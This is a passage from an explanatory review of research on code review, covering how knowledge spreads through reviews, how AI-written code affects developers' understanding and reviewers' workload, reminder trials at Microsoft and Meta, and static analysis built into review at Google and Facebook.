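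These figures are upper limits, and the real spread could be anywhere below them. If people pass on a piece of information in only half of the reviews where they could, it has a 12.5 percent chance of getting through a chain of three reviews and a 0.4 percent chance of getting through a chain of eight. Several chains may connect the same two people, which would raise the chance, but the real spread still depends mostly on a probability that nobody has measured. The simulation also counts an approval as participation, so a company whose reviewers approve everything silently could have the same upper limit as one whose reviewers discuss every design.

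The Microsoft limit may be too high even for a best case. Fourteen accounts each took part in more than 500 reviews in four weeks, including one that took part in 8,249, or about 50 per working hour. Dorner and colleagues suspected that these accounts were automated but kept them because they could not check. On the other hand, the simulation ignores people who read a review after it closes, as Sadowski and colleagues found developers at Google do.

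### Ownership and defects

Spreading knowledge is worth the effort only if it matters who knows the code. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) found that Windows Vista and Windows 7 components with more minor contributors (developers who had each made less than 5 percent of the changes) tended to have more failures, both before and after release.

Sadowski and colleagues cite this study as a reason to review minor contributors' changes more closely. Google does this by requiring approval from an owner of the code. The study doesn't prove that minor contributors cause failures, since a component that often breaks may attract outsiders to fix it. But the association has held up fairly well. Minor authors were also among the best predictors of defects in Krutauz and colleagues' analysis of Chrome.

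Counting only the changes people write can miss people who know the code. Suppose a senior developer has written 2 of the last 100 changes to the payment code and reviewed 60 of the others. By the Microsoft definition, this developer is a minor contributor, the same as a newcomer who has written two changes and reviewed none. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) counted reviews as well as authorship in Qt and the cloud software OpenStack. They found that many people who had written none of a module's changes had reviewed some of them. Post-release defects were more likely in modules where a larger share of the people involved had little experience writing or reviewing the code.

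This is some evidence that people who review a module tend to know it, because if review counts were pure noise, they should not have helped to explain defects. But project histories often leave other explanations open. Stable, well-run modules may keep the same reviewers for years and have few defects for other reasons.

### Choosing reviewers so that knowledge survives

Tools that suggest reviewers usually favour people who already know the code. Google's tool ranks people who have recently edited or reviewed the files first. New team members have no such history, so teams have to add them themselves. If a team always followed such suggestions, knowledge of each file would stay with the same few people, and some of it would be lost when they left.

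In *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation* (2020), Mirsaeedi and Rigby tested a reviewer recommendation tool that also accounts for people leaving the project. It normally suggests an experienced reviewer who doesn't have many reviews waiting. If only one person knows a file in the change, it suggests someone less familiar with the code, so that a second person learns the file. They replayed the review histories of real projects, replacing some of the original reviewers with the tool's suggestions. In these simulations, the tool reduced the number of files that nobody would know after people left, without reducing the reviewers' overall expertise.

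At the shop, the tool would send a routine change in the refund code to a second developer if only one person had ever worked on that code. The second developer's review might be worse, since at Microsoft only about a third of comments from people reviewing a file for the first time were useful. A team would therefore do better to train its second person on a simple change than on a risky one.

The simulation did not test whether the second person could take over. It counted a file as known once someone had edited or reviewed it, so assigning a new reviewer reduced the risk by definition. If reading one diff teaches people little, the real benefit is smaller than the simulated one.

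### What remains when an agent writes the code

When one person writes a change and another reviews it, two people have at least read the code. If an agent writes the change, the developer who prompted it and a colleague may both read it, or the developer may leave the reading to the colleague, so that only one person has read it. If the developer doesn't read it and only an AI tool reviews it, nobody has. Whatever a reviewer explains to the agent is usually lost after the task.

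Depending on whose account an agent's change appears under, a count of the files a developer has edited may include files they never opened or omit files they read line by line.

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on what people know about code they wrote with AI. In its experiment, 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. One task was to write something new, such as a program for managing a gift list, and the other was to extend existing code, such as a Snake game. The experimenters randomly assigned the order and which task allowed AI.

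After each task, OpenAI's o1 model generated up to nine questions about the code the participant had produced, such as where the program checked a limit or why the participant had chosen a particular method. Participants had 20 minutes to answer in writing and could look at their code but not use AI. The researchers threw out 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or unclear, and graded the answers without knowing which tasks had been done with AI.

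| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completeness of the task, out of 100 | 84 | 35 |
| Median share of questions answered correctly | 87.5% | 100% |
| Average share correct, bachelor's students | 82% | 85% |
| Average share correct, tests written from scratch by master's students | 55% | 93% |

Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for experience, the task and other factors, using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (plausible range 1 to 11). The drop was largest where the AI helped most. Master's students who used it to write tests completed a median of 100 percent of the task, against 42.5 percent without it, but could answer far fewer questions about the result.

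The average loss is modest, and it is less certain for experienced people. Among the 22 professionals and researchers, the estimated effect was about the same size, but with so few people it could easily have been due to chance. The experiment may understate the loss, because many participants answered every question correctly without AI, and harder questions might have revealed a larger gap. Participants could also consult their code, so the experiment tested how well they could find their way around it rather than how well they remembered it.

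The participants had Copilot in their editor and could use other assistants as they worked, so they had probably seen much of the code as it appeared. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent may see none of it until the end. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose agents had written both the specification and the code. Of the things they rated, their own knowledge of the code scored lowest. Students who had read more of the agent's code rated their knowledge somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.35). Reading may have taught them the code, but the sample is small, the students rated themselves, and those who understand code more easily may read more of it.

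People may accept responsibility for code they don't know well. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, the 30 participants felt less ownership of code as the AI contributed more, but their willingness to answer for it in a working system stayed fairly stable. Before coding agents, a developer responsible for code had usually written it or worked on it. A company that relies on agents can list a responsible person for every file and still have nobody who can explain a file when something breaks.

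AI tools may also change who contributes. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that less active contributors to open source projects did more development work after their projects adopted Copilot. The number of revisions to pull requests also rose by 2.4 percent. If the Windows results apply here, more changes from less active contributors mean more risk, although the minor contributors to Windows at least had to understand the code well enough to edit it themselves.

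*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) estimates how AI use could affect a project's truck factor, the number of developers who would have to leave before the project was in serious trouble. The researchers recalculated the truck factors of 24 projects in five scenarios of AI use. The truck factor fell in 86 of the 120 calculations, by a median of two developers, and rose in one. The median had been 17, so most projects would not have been in immediate danger. The estimates assume that people know less about code that AI helped to write, and they leave out what reviewers learn.

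In Dorner and colleagues' terms, a review of an agent's change by one person connects nobody. The reviewer may learn about the code, but nothing can pass between colleagues because no other human takes part. Counting the agent as a participant would be misleading, because an agent that worked on hundreds of changes would look like the best-connected member of the company, much like the 14 suspicious accounts at Microsoft, even if it retained nothing from one review to the next. A team could give its agents a shared file of lessons from past reviews to pass on some information, but developers would learn from it only if they read it.

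Martin-Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of human knowledge may matter less if agents also do the maintenance. They also cite an experiment with 151 participants in which developers worked on code that other people had written, some of it with AI assistants. It found no consistent sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. This suggests that people can take over code whose author isn't available, at least for small tasks, but it doesn't show what happens to a large system after years in which few people have read the code.

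The question method from Martin-Lopez and colleagues would also work for reviewers. Researchers could randomly assign developers to review some of an agent's changes and not others, then ask them a month later how the code works. Comparing the answers for reviewed and unreviewed changes would show how much reviewers learn from one review. Repeating the test on changes written by people would show whether reviewers learn less when there is no colleague to explain the code.

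## Company logs and field trials on how long review takes

Spreading knowledge through review takes developers' time, both to read changes and to wait for someone else to read theirs. Company logs can measure both. At Google, Microsoft and Meta, changes have spent most of their review time waiting, and reminders can shorten the wait. Newer data from a company where AI tools now write most of the code suggest that reviewers there have a different problem, too much to read.

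### Google's review logs

Sadowski and colleagues took their nine million changes from Critique's logs for January 2014 to July 2016. They counted anyone who approved a change as a reviewer, and left out changes that had no reviewer, had not yet merged, or came from automated programs. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer. More than 10 percent altered a single line, and about 90 percent touched fewer than ten files.

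The median change completed review in under four hours. Authors typically waited less than an hour for the first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. On weekdays, 70 percent of changes merged within a day of the author's request for review. More than 80 percent of changes needed at most one round of responding to comments.

The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. To estimate how long the reviewing took, the researchers tracked developers for five weeks from October 2016. They grouped each person's actions on someone else's change, such as opening the diff or writing a comment, into sessions that ended after a gap of more than ten minutes. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, and the average was 3.2 hours.

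Dividing 2.6 hours by four changes gives almost 40 minutes per change, but reading 24 lines at 200 lines an hour takes only 7 minutes. Some of the difference is time spent writing comments, checking revisions and reading the surrounding code. The 40-minute figure is also misleading because a few changes are far longer than the median and take up much of the reading time.

Czerwonka and colleagues give a higher figure than Google's, six hours a week, from a survey in which open source developers estimated their own time. People may overestimate, and logs don't record conversations outside the review tool, so the comparison doesn't prove that Google's developers spend half as long on review as others do.

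Google surveyed engineers who had recently sent out a change, and 44 answered. All 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but they were less enthusiastic about the review they had just received. Twenty-four said it had been a good use of their time, 14 were neutral and 6 disagreed. The least satisfied had made tiny changes, or changes whose only purpose was to trigger another process. Only two said that the comments had found a bug. The engineers answered as authors, so the survey doesn't show whether reviewers thought their own time was well spent.

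### Why reviews took longer at Microsoft

Rigby and Bird found median approval times of 14.7, 18.9 and 19.8 hours for three Microsoft products, compared with less than four hours for the whole review at Google. Czerwonka and colleagues put the Microsoft median at about 24 hours, but they cite only Rigby and Bird for this, so it doesn't look like a separate measurement.

Sadowski and colleagues attribute Google's fast reviews mainly to a culture of quick replies, and think that having a single reviewer also helps. For example, if each reviewer independently has a 50 percent chance of approving a change within four hours, an author who needs one approval will have it by then half of the time. An author who waits for two reviewers, the usual number at Microsoft, will have both approvals by then only a quarter of the time.

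Google's changes were also smaller. Every change required review, so reviewing was a fixed part of everyone's day, whereas CodeFlow let authors merge without approval. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so the logs can't show which mattered most.

The Chromium OS median of 15.7 hours is also hard to compare with Google's because Rigby and Bird's data exclude silent approvals. These make up most of Google's reviews and are probably the fastest, so the comparison is biased in Google's favor.

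### Whether smaller changes merge sooner

Companies often advise developers to keep changes small so that they merge quickly. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi tested this advice in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), using 845,316 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. The median pull request changed 22 lines and merged in about 17 hours.

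The rank correlation between size and time to merge was 0.26. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across the ten languages and barely varied with the day of the week. The researchers repeated the analysis on 401,790 reviews from eight projects that used other review tools and found correlations between 0.13 and 0.30. They concluded that size and time to merge are unrelated.

That conclusion is too strong, because larger changes do tend to take longer, and the correlation is positive in every language and project. But a correlation of 0.26 is weak. It accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the rankings (0.26 squared), so an author can't predict much from size alone.

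Kudrjavets and colleagues list earlier studies that disagree about how a change's size affects review time. Kononenko, Rose and colleagues found that size had a significant effect on review time in one Shopify project with 1,475 pull requests. Jiang, Adams and German found that larger changes to the Linux kernel took longer to review but not longer to integrate. Chen, Rigby and Nagappan tried to predict how long changes at Meta would spend in review (*Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*, 2022). The best predictor was the day of the week, because changes sent out near a weekend often wait until Monday. Once they removed weekends, neither size nor the number of meetings in the reviewers' calendars improved the predictions much.

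These results are consistent with each other if most of the delay is waiting. A reviewer in meetings until three o'clock can't start a 20-line change any sooner than a 200-line one, and then reading takes minutes for the first and perhaps an hour for the second. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022), an analysis of half a million reviews, found delays before the first response and between approval and merging.

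None of this research tested what happens when an author splits a large change. Suppose a developer at the online shop divides a 600-line feature into six changes, each dependent on the one before. If the developer has to wait 17 hours for each to merge, the feature takes 102 hours. A single 600-line change would be finished sooner even if it took 85 hours, five times the median. If the tool lets reviewers read all six changes at once, splitting adds much less delay, and colleagues can use the early parts sooner.

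### What practitioners expect

*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) reports a survey in which developers ranked time to merge first among three measures of review speed, followed by time to approval and then time to first response. The survey received 75 usable answers, 39 from people in industry and 36 from open source contributors. Kudrjavets and Rastogi recruited people through social media and project mailing lists, and 62 percent had more than ten years' experience, so the sample probably overrepresents experienced people with strong opinions. The industry and open source groups differed significantly on only 4 of 24 items.

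Respondents strongly opposed giving up review, but under some conditions they would accept merging first and reviewing afterwards. The median respondent would accept a change of up to 800 lines, about ten times what many guidelines suggest. Reading that many at 200 lines an hour would take four hours.

Written rules on response time differ more between industry and open source than the survey answers do. Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, and Palantir, a data analysis company, asks for reviews within hours. Linux contributors may wait more than a week at busy times, and several open source projects ask contributors to wait a week before sending a reminder.

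### Reminding people at Microsoft

A reminder can work only if somebody is holding up the change. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) examined 200 Microsoft pull requests that had been open for at least two weeks. Of these, 130 were waiting for their authors and 70 for reviewers. Some authors had not answered comments, and others had approval but had not merged.

The researchers built a tool, also called Nudge, that works in three steps:

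1. A model predicts how long a new pull request should take, using features such as its size.
2. If the pull request takes longer than that, the tool checks for recent activity, and waits at least another 24 hours if it finds any.
3. The tool identifies the author or reviewers whose turn it is, and posts a comment that triggers an email to them.

In a nine-month trial across 147 code repositories, researchers randomly assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests to three groups. Those without a reminder stayed open for an average of 197.2 hours. Reminders based only on a prediction of how long the pull request would take cut this to 112.6 hours, and the full tool cut it to 77.7 hours, 61 percent less than with no reminder. Developers marked 73 percent of the full tool's reminders as helpful, compared with 44 percent of the simpler ones, which sometimes went to authors who were waiting for a reviewer.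 The predictions were poor, with an average error of 33 hours, compared with 36 hours for guessing the average time for every pull request.

The 61 percent applies only to pull requests that were already late. Abandoned pull requests also counted as finished, so some of the time saved came from closing work that would never merge. The reminded and unreminded pull requests belonged to the same projects. If reviewers put off unreminded changes to deal with reminded ones, the unreminded changes took longer than they otherwise would have, and the trial overstated the benefit.

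Maddila and colleagues did not measure review quality. They assumed that reminders only move work earlier, but acknowledged that people under pressure might rush. Microsoft went on to use Nudge in 8,000 repositories in 2021. About 84 percent of reminded pull requests closed within a week, close to the 82 percent in the trial, but the wider rollout had no comparison group without reminders.

### Meta's trial and its checks

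Meta (2022) reports on its engineering blog that 84.7 percent of the developers it surveyed were satisfied with how long their changes spent in review. The median wait was a few hours, but developers were less satisfied the longer their slowest quarter of changes took. Reviews began to feel slow after about 24 hours. Meta therefore built NudgeBot, which finds changes that have had no action for 24 hours and sends a chat message to the reviewers most likely to respond, judged partly by how often they have reviewed the author's work before.

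*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports the trial of NudgeBot's reminders, and Engineering Enablement's newsletter article *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* adds details of its design. The researchers grouped developers who often reviewed one another's changes and assigned whole groups at random, so that reminders in one half of the trial were less likely to delay work in the other. For 28 days, about 15,000 developers had NudgeBot and about 16,000 did not.

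| | Microsoft's Nudge | Meta's NudgeBot |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a reminder | the author or the reviewers | reviewers only |
| Unit of random assignment | the pull request | a group of developers |
| Main result | 61% less time open, for overdue pull requests | 6.8% less time waiting for reviewers, for all changes |
| Other result | 73% of reminders marked helpful | 11.9% drop in the share of changes taking over three days |
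| Check on quality | none | time reviewers spent looking at changes |

The percentages are so different partly because Meta's average includes the many changes that never needed a reminder and leaves out time spent waiting for authors. Meta's main result is also less certain than its size suggests. If NudgeBot had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 5 percent of trials (p = 0.049). The evidence is stronger for the time to a reviewer's first action, which fell by 9.9 percent (p = 0.010).

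Meta worried that faster reviews might mean approvals without reading, so it tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours. Neither changed significantly. Rigby and colleagues used a similar check in their trial, which showed that naming an individual reviewer also speeds up review. Such checks are better than none, but a reviewer can look at a change for as long as before and take in less of it, and neither trial counted missed defects.

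Another feature at Meta offers reviewers the next change they are likely to want to review when they finish one, an idea borrowed from streaming services that play the next episode automatically. Meta reports that review actions per day, such as comments and approvals, rose by 17 percent overall. Developers who used the feature performed 44 percent more review actions than the average reviewer, though keen reviewers were probably more likely to use it. The post gives no result for reading time, and reviewers who move straight from one change to the next may be more prone to the habituation that Yu and colleagues looked for.

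### A company told to double its output

Reminders assume that reviewers have time to review but have put it off or forgotten. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company where reviewers may no longer have had that time. The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers, whose use of AI coding tools it did not limit. In June 2025 its head of technology set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers, none of whom worked there, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

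The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. Developers had started using AI tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about half. Other factors that affected the whole company may have caused the rest of the increase.

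The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. By these figures, the number of pull requests with human review grew about 2.4 times, and the number without it grew about 9 times.

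| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The table is approximate because the shares are rounded. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers therefore stayed about as active, but nearly all of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and late in the period the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

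Pull requests also became longer. The median rose from 35 to 61 lines, so a reviewer with twice as many pull requests to read would have

2 × (61 ÷ 35) ≈ 3.5

times as many lines. At a constant reading speed, someone who had spent 2.6 hours a week on review, the median at Google, would need about nine. Someone who kept to 2.6 hours would have to read 3.5 times as fast, for instance at 700 lines an hour instead of 200, and in Paulk's data faster readers found a smaller share of the defects.

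A calculation from medians is rough, because total reading depends on the average size. If three changes have 10, 35 and 1,000 lines, and the middle one grows to 61, the median rises by 74 percent but the total by less than 3 percent. At the company, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. Dividing by the number of pull requests shows that the average size rose only 16 percent, from about 247 lines to 288. Calculated from averages, the reading load per reviewer grew by a factor of about 2.3.

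Neither estimate is clearly better. Very large pull requests raise the average, but they often contain generated or moved code that a sensible reviewer skims. Both estimates also include pull requests that nobody read. The number of pull requests per reviewer rose by a factor of about 1.6 if we count only those with a human review.

| Growth in lines per reviewer | Using median size | Using average size |
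|---|---|---|
| If people read every pull request | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |
| If they read only those with a human review | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The second row assumes that reviewed pull requests were as long as the others and that people read the ones they silently approved. If they read less, the real increase was smaller.

Careful review got slower. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth at first took at least 63 hours from the first commit to the merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests eased in 2026 because more of them received no human comment. Pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

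Reminders could do little about a shortage like this. As Maddila and colleagues point out, Nudge does not reduce the work a pull request requires, and a developer who responds to a reminder puts off something else. If everyone's queue is full, the postponed work may be another review.

The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it isn't typical, but Meta seems to have a similar problem. Engineering Enablement's *what are code reviews even for* reports that significant lines per change at Meta rose by 106 percent over a year and changes per developer by 51 percent, which together mean about 3.1 times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, despite NudgeBot.

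### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

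This is reasonable evidence that the company did not start merging many changes so bad that developers had to revert them immediately. It is much weaker evidence about faults that are smaller or take longer to notice. If the online shop's refunds came out a cent short, people might not notice until an accountant checked the year's totals, and a developer would then correct the rounding without reverting the original change. Code that works but is hard to maintain would not cause a revert either.

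The measure also can't show whether changes that nobody had read were undone more often, because he and colleagues counted the pull requests that were reverts without tracing each one to the change it undid. A flat revert rate doesn't mean that human comments had been useless. AI review expanded and the coding models improved while human comments became rarer, and either could have made up for any loss.

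Bug fixes may reveal harm that the revert rate misses. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Part of the difference may come from labelling, because the researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify. They also couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. But if AI makes it quicker to repair a fault than to undo the change that caused it, an increase in faults could lead to more bug fixes without raising the revert rate.

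## Static analysis built into review at Google and Facebook

Software can do part of the checking if reviewers have more code than they can read. Static analysis tools, or analysers, examine code without running it and warn about patterns that often cause trouble, such as a variable the program never uses. Developers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) mostly ignored these warnings when they arrived as a separate list, but acted on many of them when they arrived during review.

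### Google's three failed attempts

Google started with FindBugs, which looks for bug patterns in Java programs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts to get developers to use it. From 2006, FindBugs ran every night over all of Google's code and listed its findings on a web page that few developers visited. The team behind it then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. In one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers went through 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44 percent but fixed only 16 percent.

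For the third attempt, the team posted the warnings as comments in the code review tool, which lasted until Google replaced that tool in 2011. Showing warnings during review was not enough on its own. Developers had lost confidence in the warnings because of false alarms, and they could filter them, so two people looking at the same change might see different ones.

### How Tricorder works

Google's next system, Tricorder, also shows warnings in review, but under stricter rules. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder* (2015), describe how it runs each time an author uploads a snapshot of a change:

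1. Tricorder first runs the analysers that need only the text of the changed files, such as one that looks for lines longer than 80 characters.
2. It works out which other programs depend on those files, then runs analysers that use this information. One of them warns if the change affects a large part of Google's code.
3. It builds the affected programs and runs the analysers that need the compiler's understanding of the code, including one that finds unused variables.

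Even the slowest analysers finish within a few minutes, so the results usually arrive before a reviewer has started. By default, most warnings appear only on lines that the change altered, so that authors don't get warnings about old code. Warnings about unused variables are an exception, because a change can delete the last use of a variable without touching the line that declares it.

The warnings appear beside human comments but in a different colour, and many include a suggested fix that the author can apply with a click. A reviewer who agrees with a warning can press "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with it. Either the author or the reviewer can press "Not useful" to send a complaint to the team that owns the analyser.

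Sadowski and colleagues counted 110 analysers covering more than 30 languages in their 2018 study of review at Google. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* gives 146 for January 2018, so the two counts probably date from different months. Teams other than the one behind Tricorder, Google's static analysis platform, had contributed 125 of the 146. Tricorder analysed about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers pressed "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and people pressed "Not useful" about 250 times.

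### What counts as a false alarm

A check can appear in review only if fewer than 10 percent of its warnings are "effective false positives", meaning warnings that developers don't act on. A correct warning that nobody understands therefore counts as an effective false positive, but a mistaken one that leads the author to make the code clearer does not. One check warned programmers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone reported a correct warning as wrong because they didn't know that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The reports stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain this.

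Checks that stop a program from compiling must have no effective false positives. The 10 percent limit for review began as a somewhat arbitrary choice, but it matches the limits other companies use.

To apply the limit, the Tricorder team calculates

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks).

In 2015, an analyser with a rate of 10 percent or more went on probation while its owners improved it, and the team could switch it off immediately if the rate passed 25 percent. By 2018, the team switched off analysers above 10 percent until their owners had repaired them. The daily figures for 2018 give an overall rate of 3 percent (250 ÷ 8,250).

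This rate measures annoyance better than accuracy, because developers can ignore a warning without pressing anything. Suppose an analyser at the online shop produces 100 warnings. Reviewers press "Please fix" on 19 and "Not useful" on one, and nobody presses either button on the other 80. The not-useful rate is 5 percent (one of 20 clicks), but as many as 81 of the warnings could be effective false positives. The true number could be much lower, since many authors fix problems in their own editor before a reviewer presses anything.

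Around 2014, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings on an average day, and developers pressed "Please fix" or "Not useful" on 764 of them. Most of the rest were on unchanged lines, which developers didn't see by default. Google had no way to measure how many warnings anyone had looked at.

### The same analyser as a nightly list and in review

Most of Google's analysers look for simple patterns in one place, while Facebook's Infer can follow a value through many functions. Infer summarises each function, noting for instance that it sometimes returns null, and uses the summary wherever other code calls that function. It therefore doesn't have to analyse the whole program again when a developer changes one function.

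*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) gives an example from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that is an extreme case of a delocalised defect. Two neighbouring lines called a function and then used its result without checking whether it was empty. The empty result came from code several calls away, and Infer's explanation of how it got there had 61 steps.

In 2014, according to O'Hearn's keynote *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, Facebook tried delivering Infer's warnings in two ways. At first, Infer ran once a night over the whole Android codebase. The Infer team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20 percent of the warnings were false, but the developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer analyse each change when a developer submitted it and post any warnings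 as review comments. Developers fixed more than 70 percent of these. Facebook later reported a fix rate of about 80 percent in an engineering post.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A warning about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to remember how that code works before they can judge the warning, whereas during review they are already thinking about the change. The nightly warnings were also hard to assign to the right person, because the developer who caused a problem might have moved to other work or left the company. A warning about a new change goes to the developer who just made the change.

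These explanations are plausible, but the two sets of warnings also differed. The nightly run reported faults already in the code, many of which had presumably survived testing and use without causing visible trouble. In review, Infer reports only problems that the change introduces. In a survey at Google, developers considered 74 percent of the problems that stopped new code from compiling to be real, compared with 21 percent of those that the same kind of check found in code already merged. Some of the rise in Infer's fix rate may therefore have come from warnings that were more worth fixing.

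Lists of problems can work when reading them is somebody's job. Facebook's Zoncolan looks for security flaws by tracing data from untrusted sources, such as text a visitor types, to sensitive parts of the website's code. It comments on changes and also gives security engineers a list of problems in existing code. In six months, it led to fixes for 211 severe problems in changes under review and 122 in existing code. Facebook accepts more false alarms from Zoncolan than from tools that look for less harmful faults, because a missed security flaw can do so much harm.

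### How many human comments an analyser could have made

Analysers save reviewers time only if they make comments that people would otherwise have to write. Three groups of researchers have estimated how many human comments analysers would replace.

*Evaluating How Static Analysis Tools Can Reduce Code Review Effort* (Singh, Sekar and colleagues, 2017) compared warnings from PMD, a free Java analyser, with 274 comments by human reviewers on 92 pull requests from 23 popular projects. PMD had also reported the issues raised in 43 of the comments (16 percent). Four new rules could have covered another 46.

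Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022), in *Concerns identified in code review*, classified 417 concerns reviewers raised in seven Java projects. They tested whether five popular analysers and a grammar checker could have found each one with no false alarms and no misses. Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, rewrote each of 1,323 comments as a rule the code had broken, then asked whether any kind of analyser could check that rule.

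| Study | Test | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | PMD as it was | 16% |
| Singh and colleagues | PMD with four more rules | 32% |
| Gunawardena and colleagues | existing tools | 22% |
| Gunawardena and colleagues | existing tools and easily written rules | 38% |
| Mehrpour and LaToza | any analyser, in principle | 76% |

The 76 percent is an upper limit, because it includes rules that nobody has written and some that would need more precise analysis than current tools can do. One of the four rules that Singh and colleagues proposed is also optimistic. It covers 18 comments, many about names that were not descriptive enough, a problem that Gunawardena and colleagues say only a person can judge reliably. Without that rule, the 32 percent falls to 26 percent.

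Gunawardena and colleagues also judged that a tool could have found all 61 concerns about the code's appearance, but only 2 of the 59 about its logic and functionality. The most common concern that a tool could detect was a stray space at the end of a line. Analysers can therefore take over some of the maintainability comments that make up most of review, but very few of the comments about functional defects. They probably save a smaller share of review time than of comments, because pointing out a stray space takes seconds.

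Analysers also give authors more to read. PMD produced 735 warnings on the pull requests that Singh and colleagues studied, so authors would have had to read about 17 warnings for each of the 43 comments prevented. Some of the other warnings may have been worth acting on even though no reviewer raised them, but Google would be unlikely to keep a tool that produced so many unwanted warnings.

### Known patterns and accepted fixes

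An analyser can report only the kinds of fault it was built to detect. Mehrpour and LaToza cite a test by Habib and Pradel, who ran Infer and two other analysers on code with 594 known bugs from 15 projects. Together, the three tools found 4.5 percent of the bugs, or about 27. Most of the missed bugs broke rules specific to a project. For example, no general-purpose analyser would have a rule for how the online shop should round refunds. However, developers had found the bugs in the sample in other ways, so it would exclude any that an analyser had caught before the code was merged.

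Fix rates show that developers accept warnings, but they don't show that the fixes prevent harm. If an edit to a code change makes a warning disappear, Facebook counts the edit as a response to that warning. Its developers had resolved more than 100,000 of Infer's warnings by 2019, but the total doesn't show how many of the faults would have affected users. In 2009, Google's engineers left most of the FindBugs warnings unfixed. Many of the warnings described real bugs, but the bugs weren't important enough to fix.

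Facebook has better evidence for two narrower tools. It found 43.3 percent of its severe security bugs through Zoncolan, more than through either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders. Another part of Infer looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it. Developers fixed only about half of the races it reported, a lower rate than for Infer's other warnings, but valued the reports because such bugs are hard to track down. In the year to March 2018, Facebook observed only three Android data races that the tool had missed, all because of errors in the tool itself.

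### AI reviewers and the 10 percent rule

AI reviewers also post comments during review, but developers reject far more of them than Google's rule would allow. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, developers rejected more than half of CodeRabbit's comments about functional defects. The figures are not directly comparable, because Google's rate counts only clicks and covers many easy comments about style, but these differences seem unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

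Noise is also harder to remove from an AI reviewer. Each Tricorder warning comes from a check whose owner can reword the warning, or fix or disable the check. A language model's comment usually doesn't come from a single rule. The tool's developers can change its instructions or filter out a type of comment, but either change may also remove useful comments. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that AI assistance may increase the work of verification, and that common benchmarks don't measure the mental effort its comments require.

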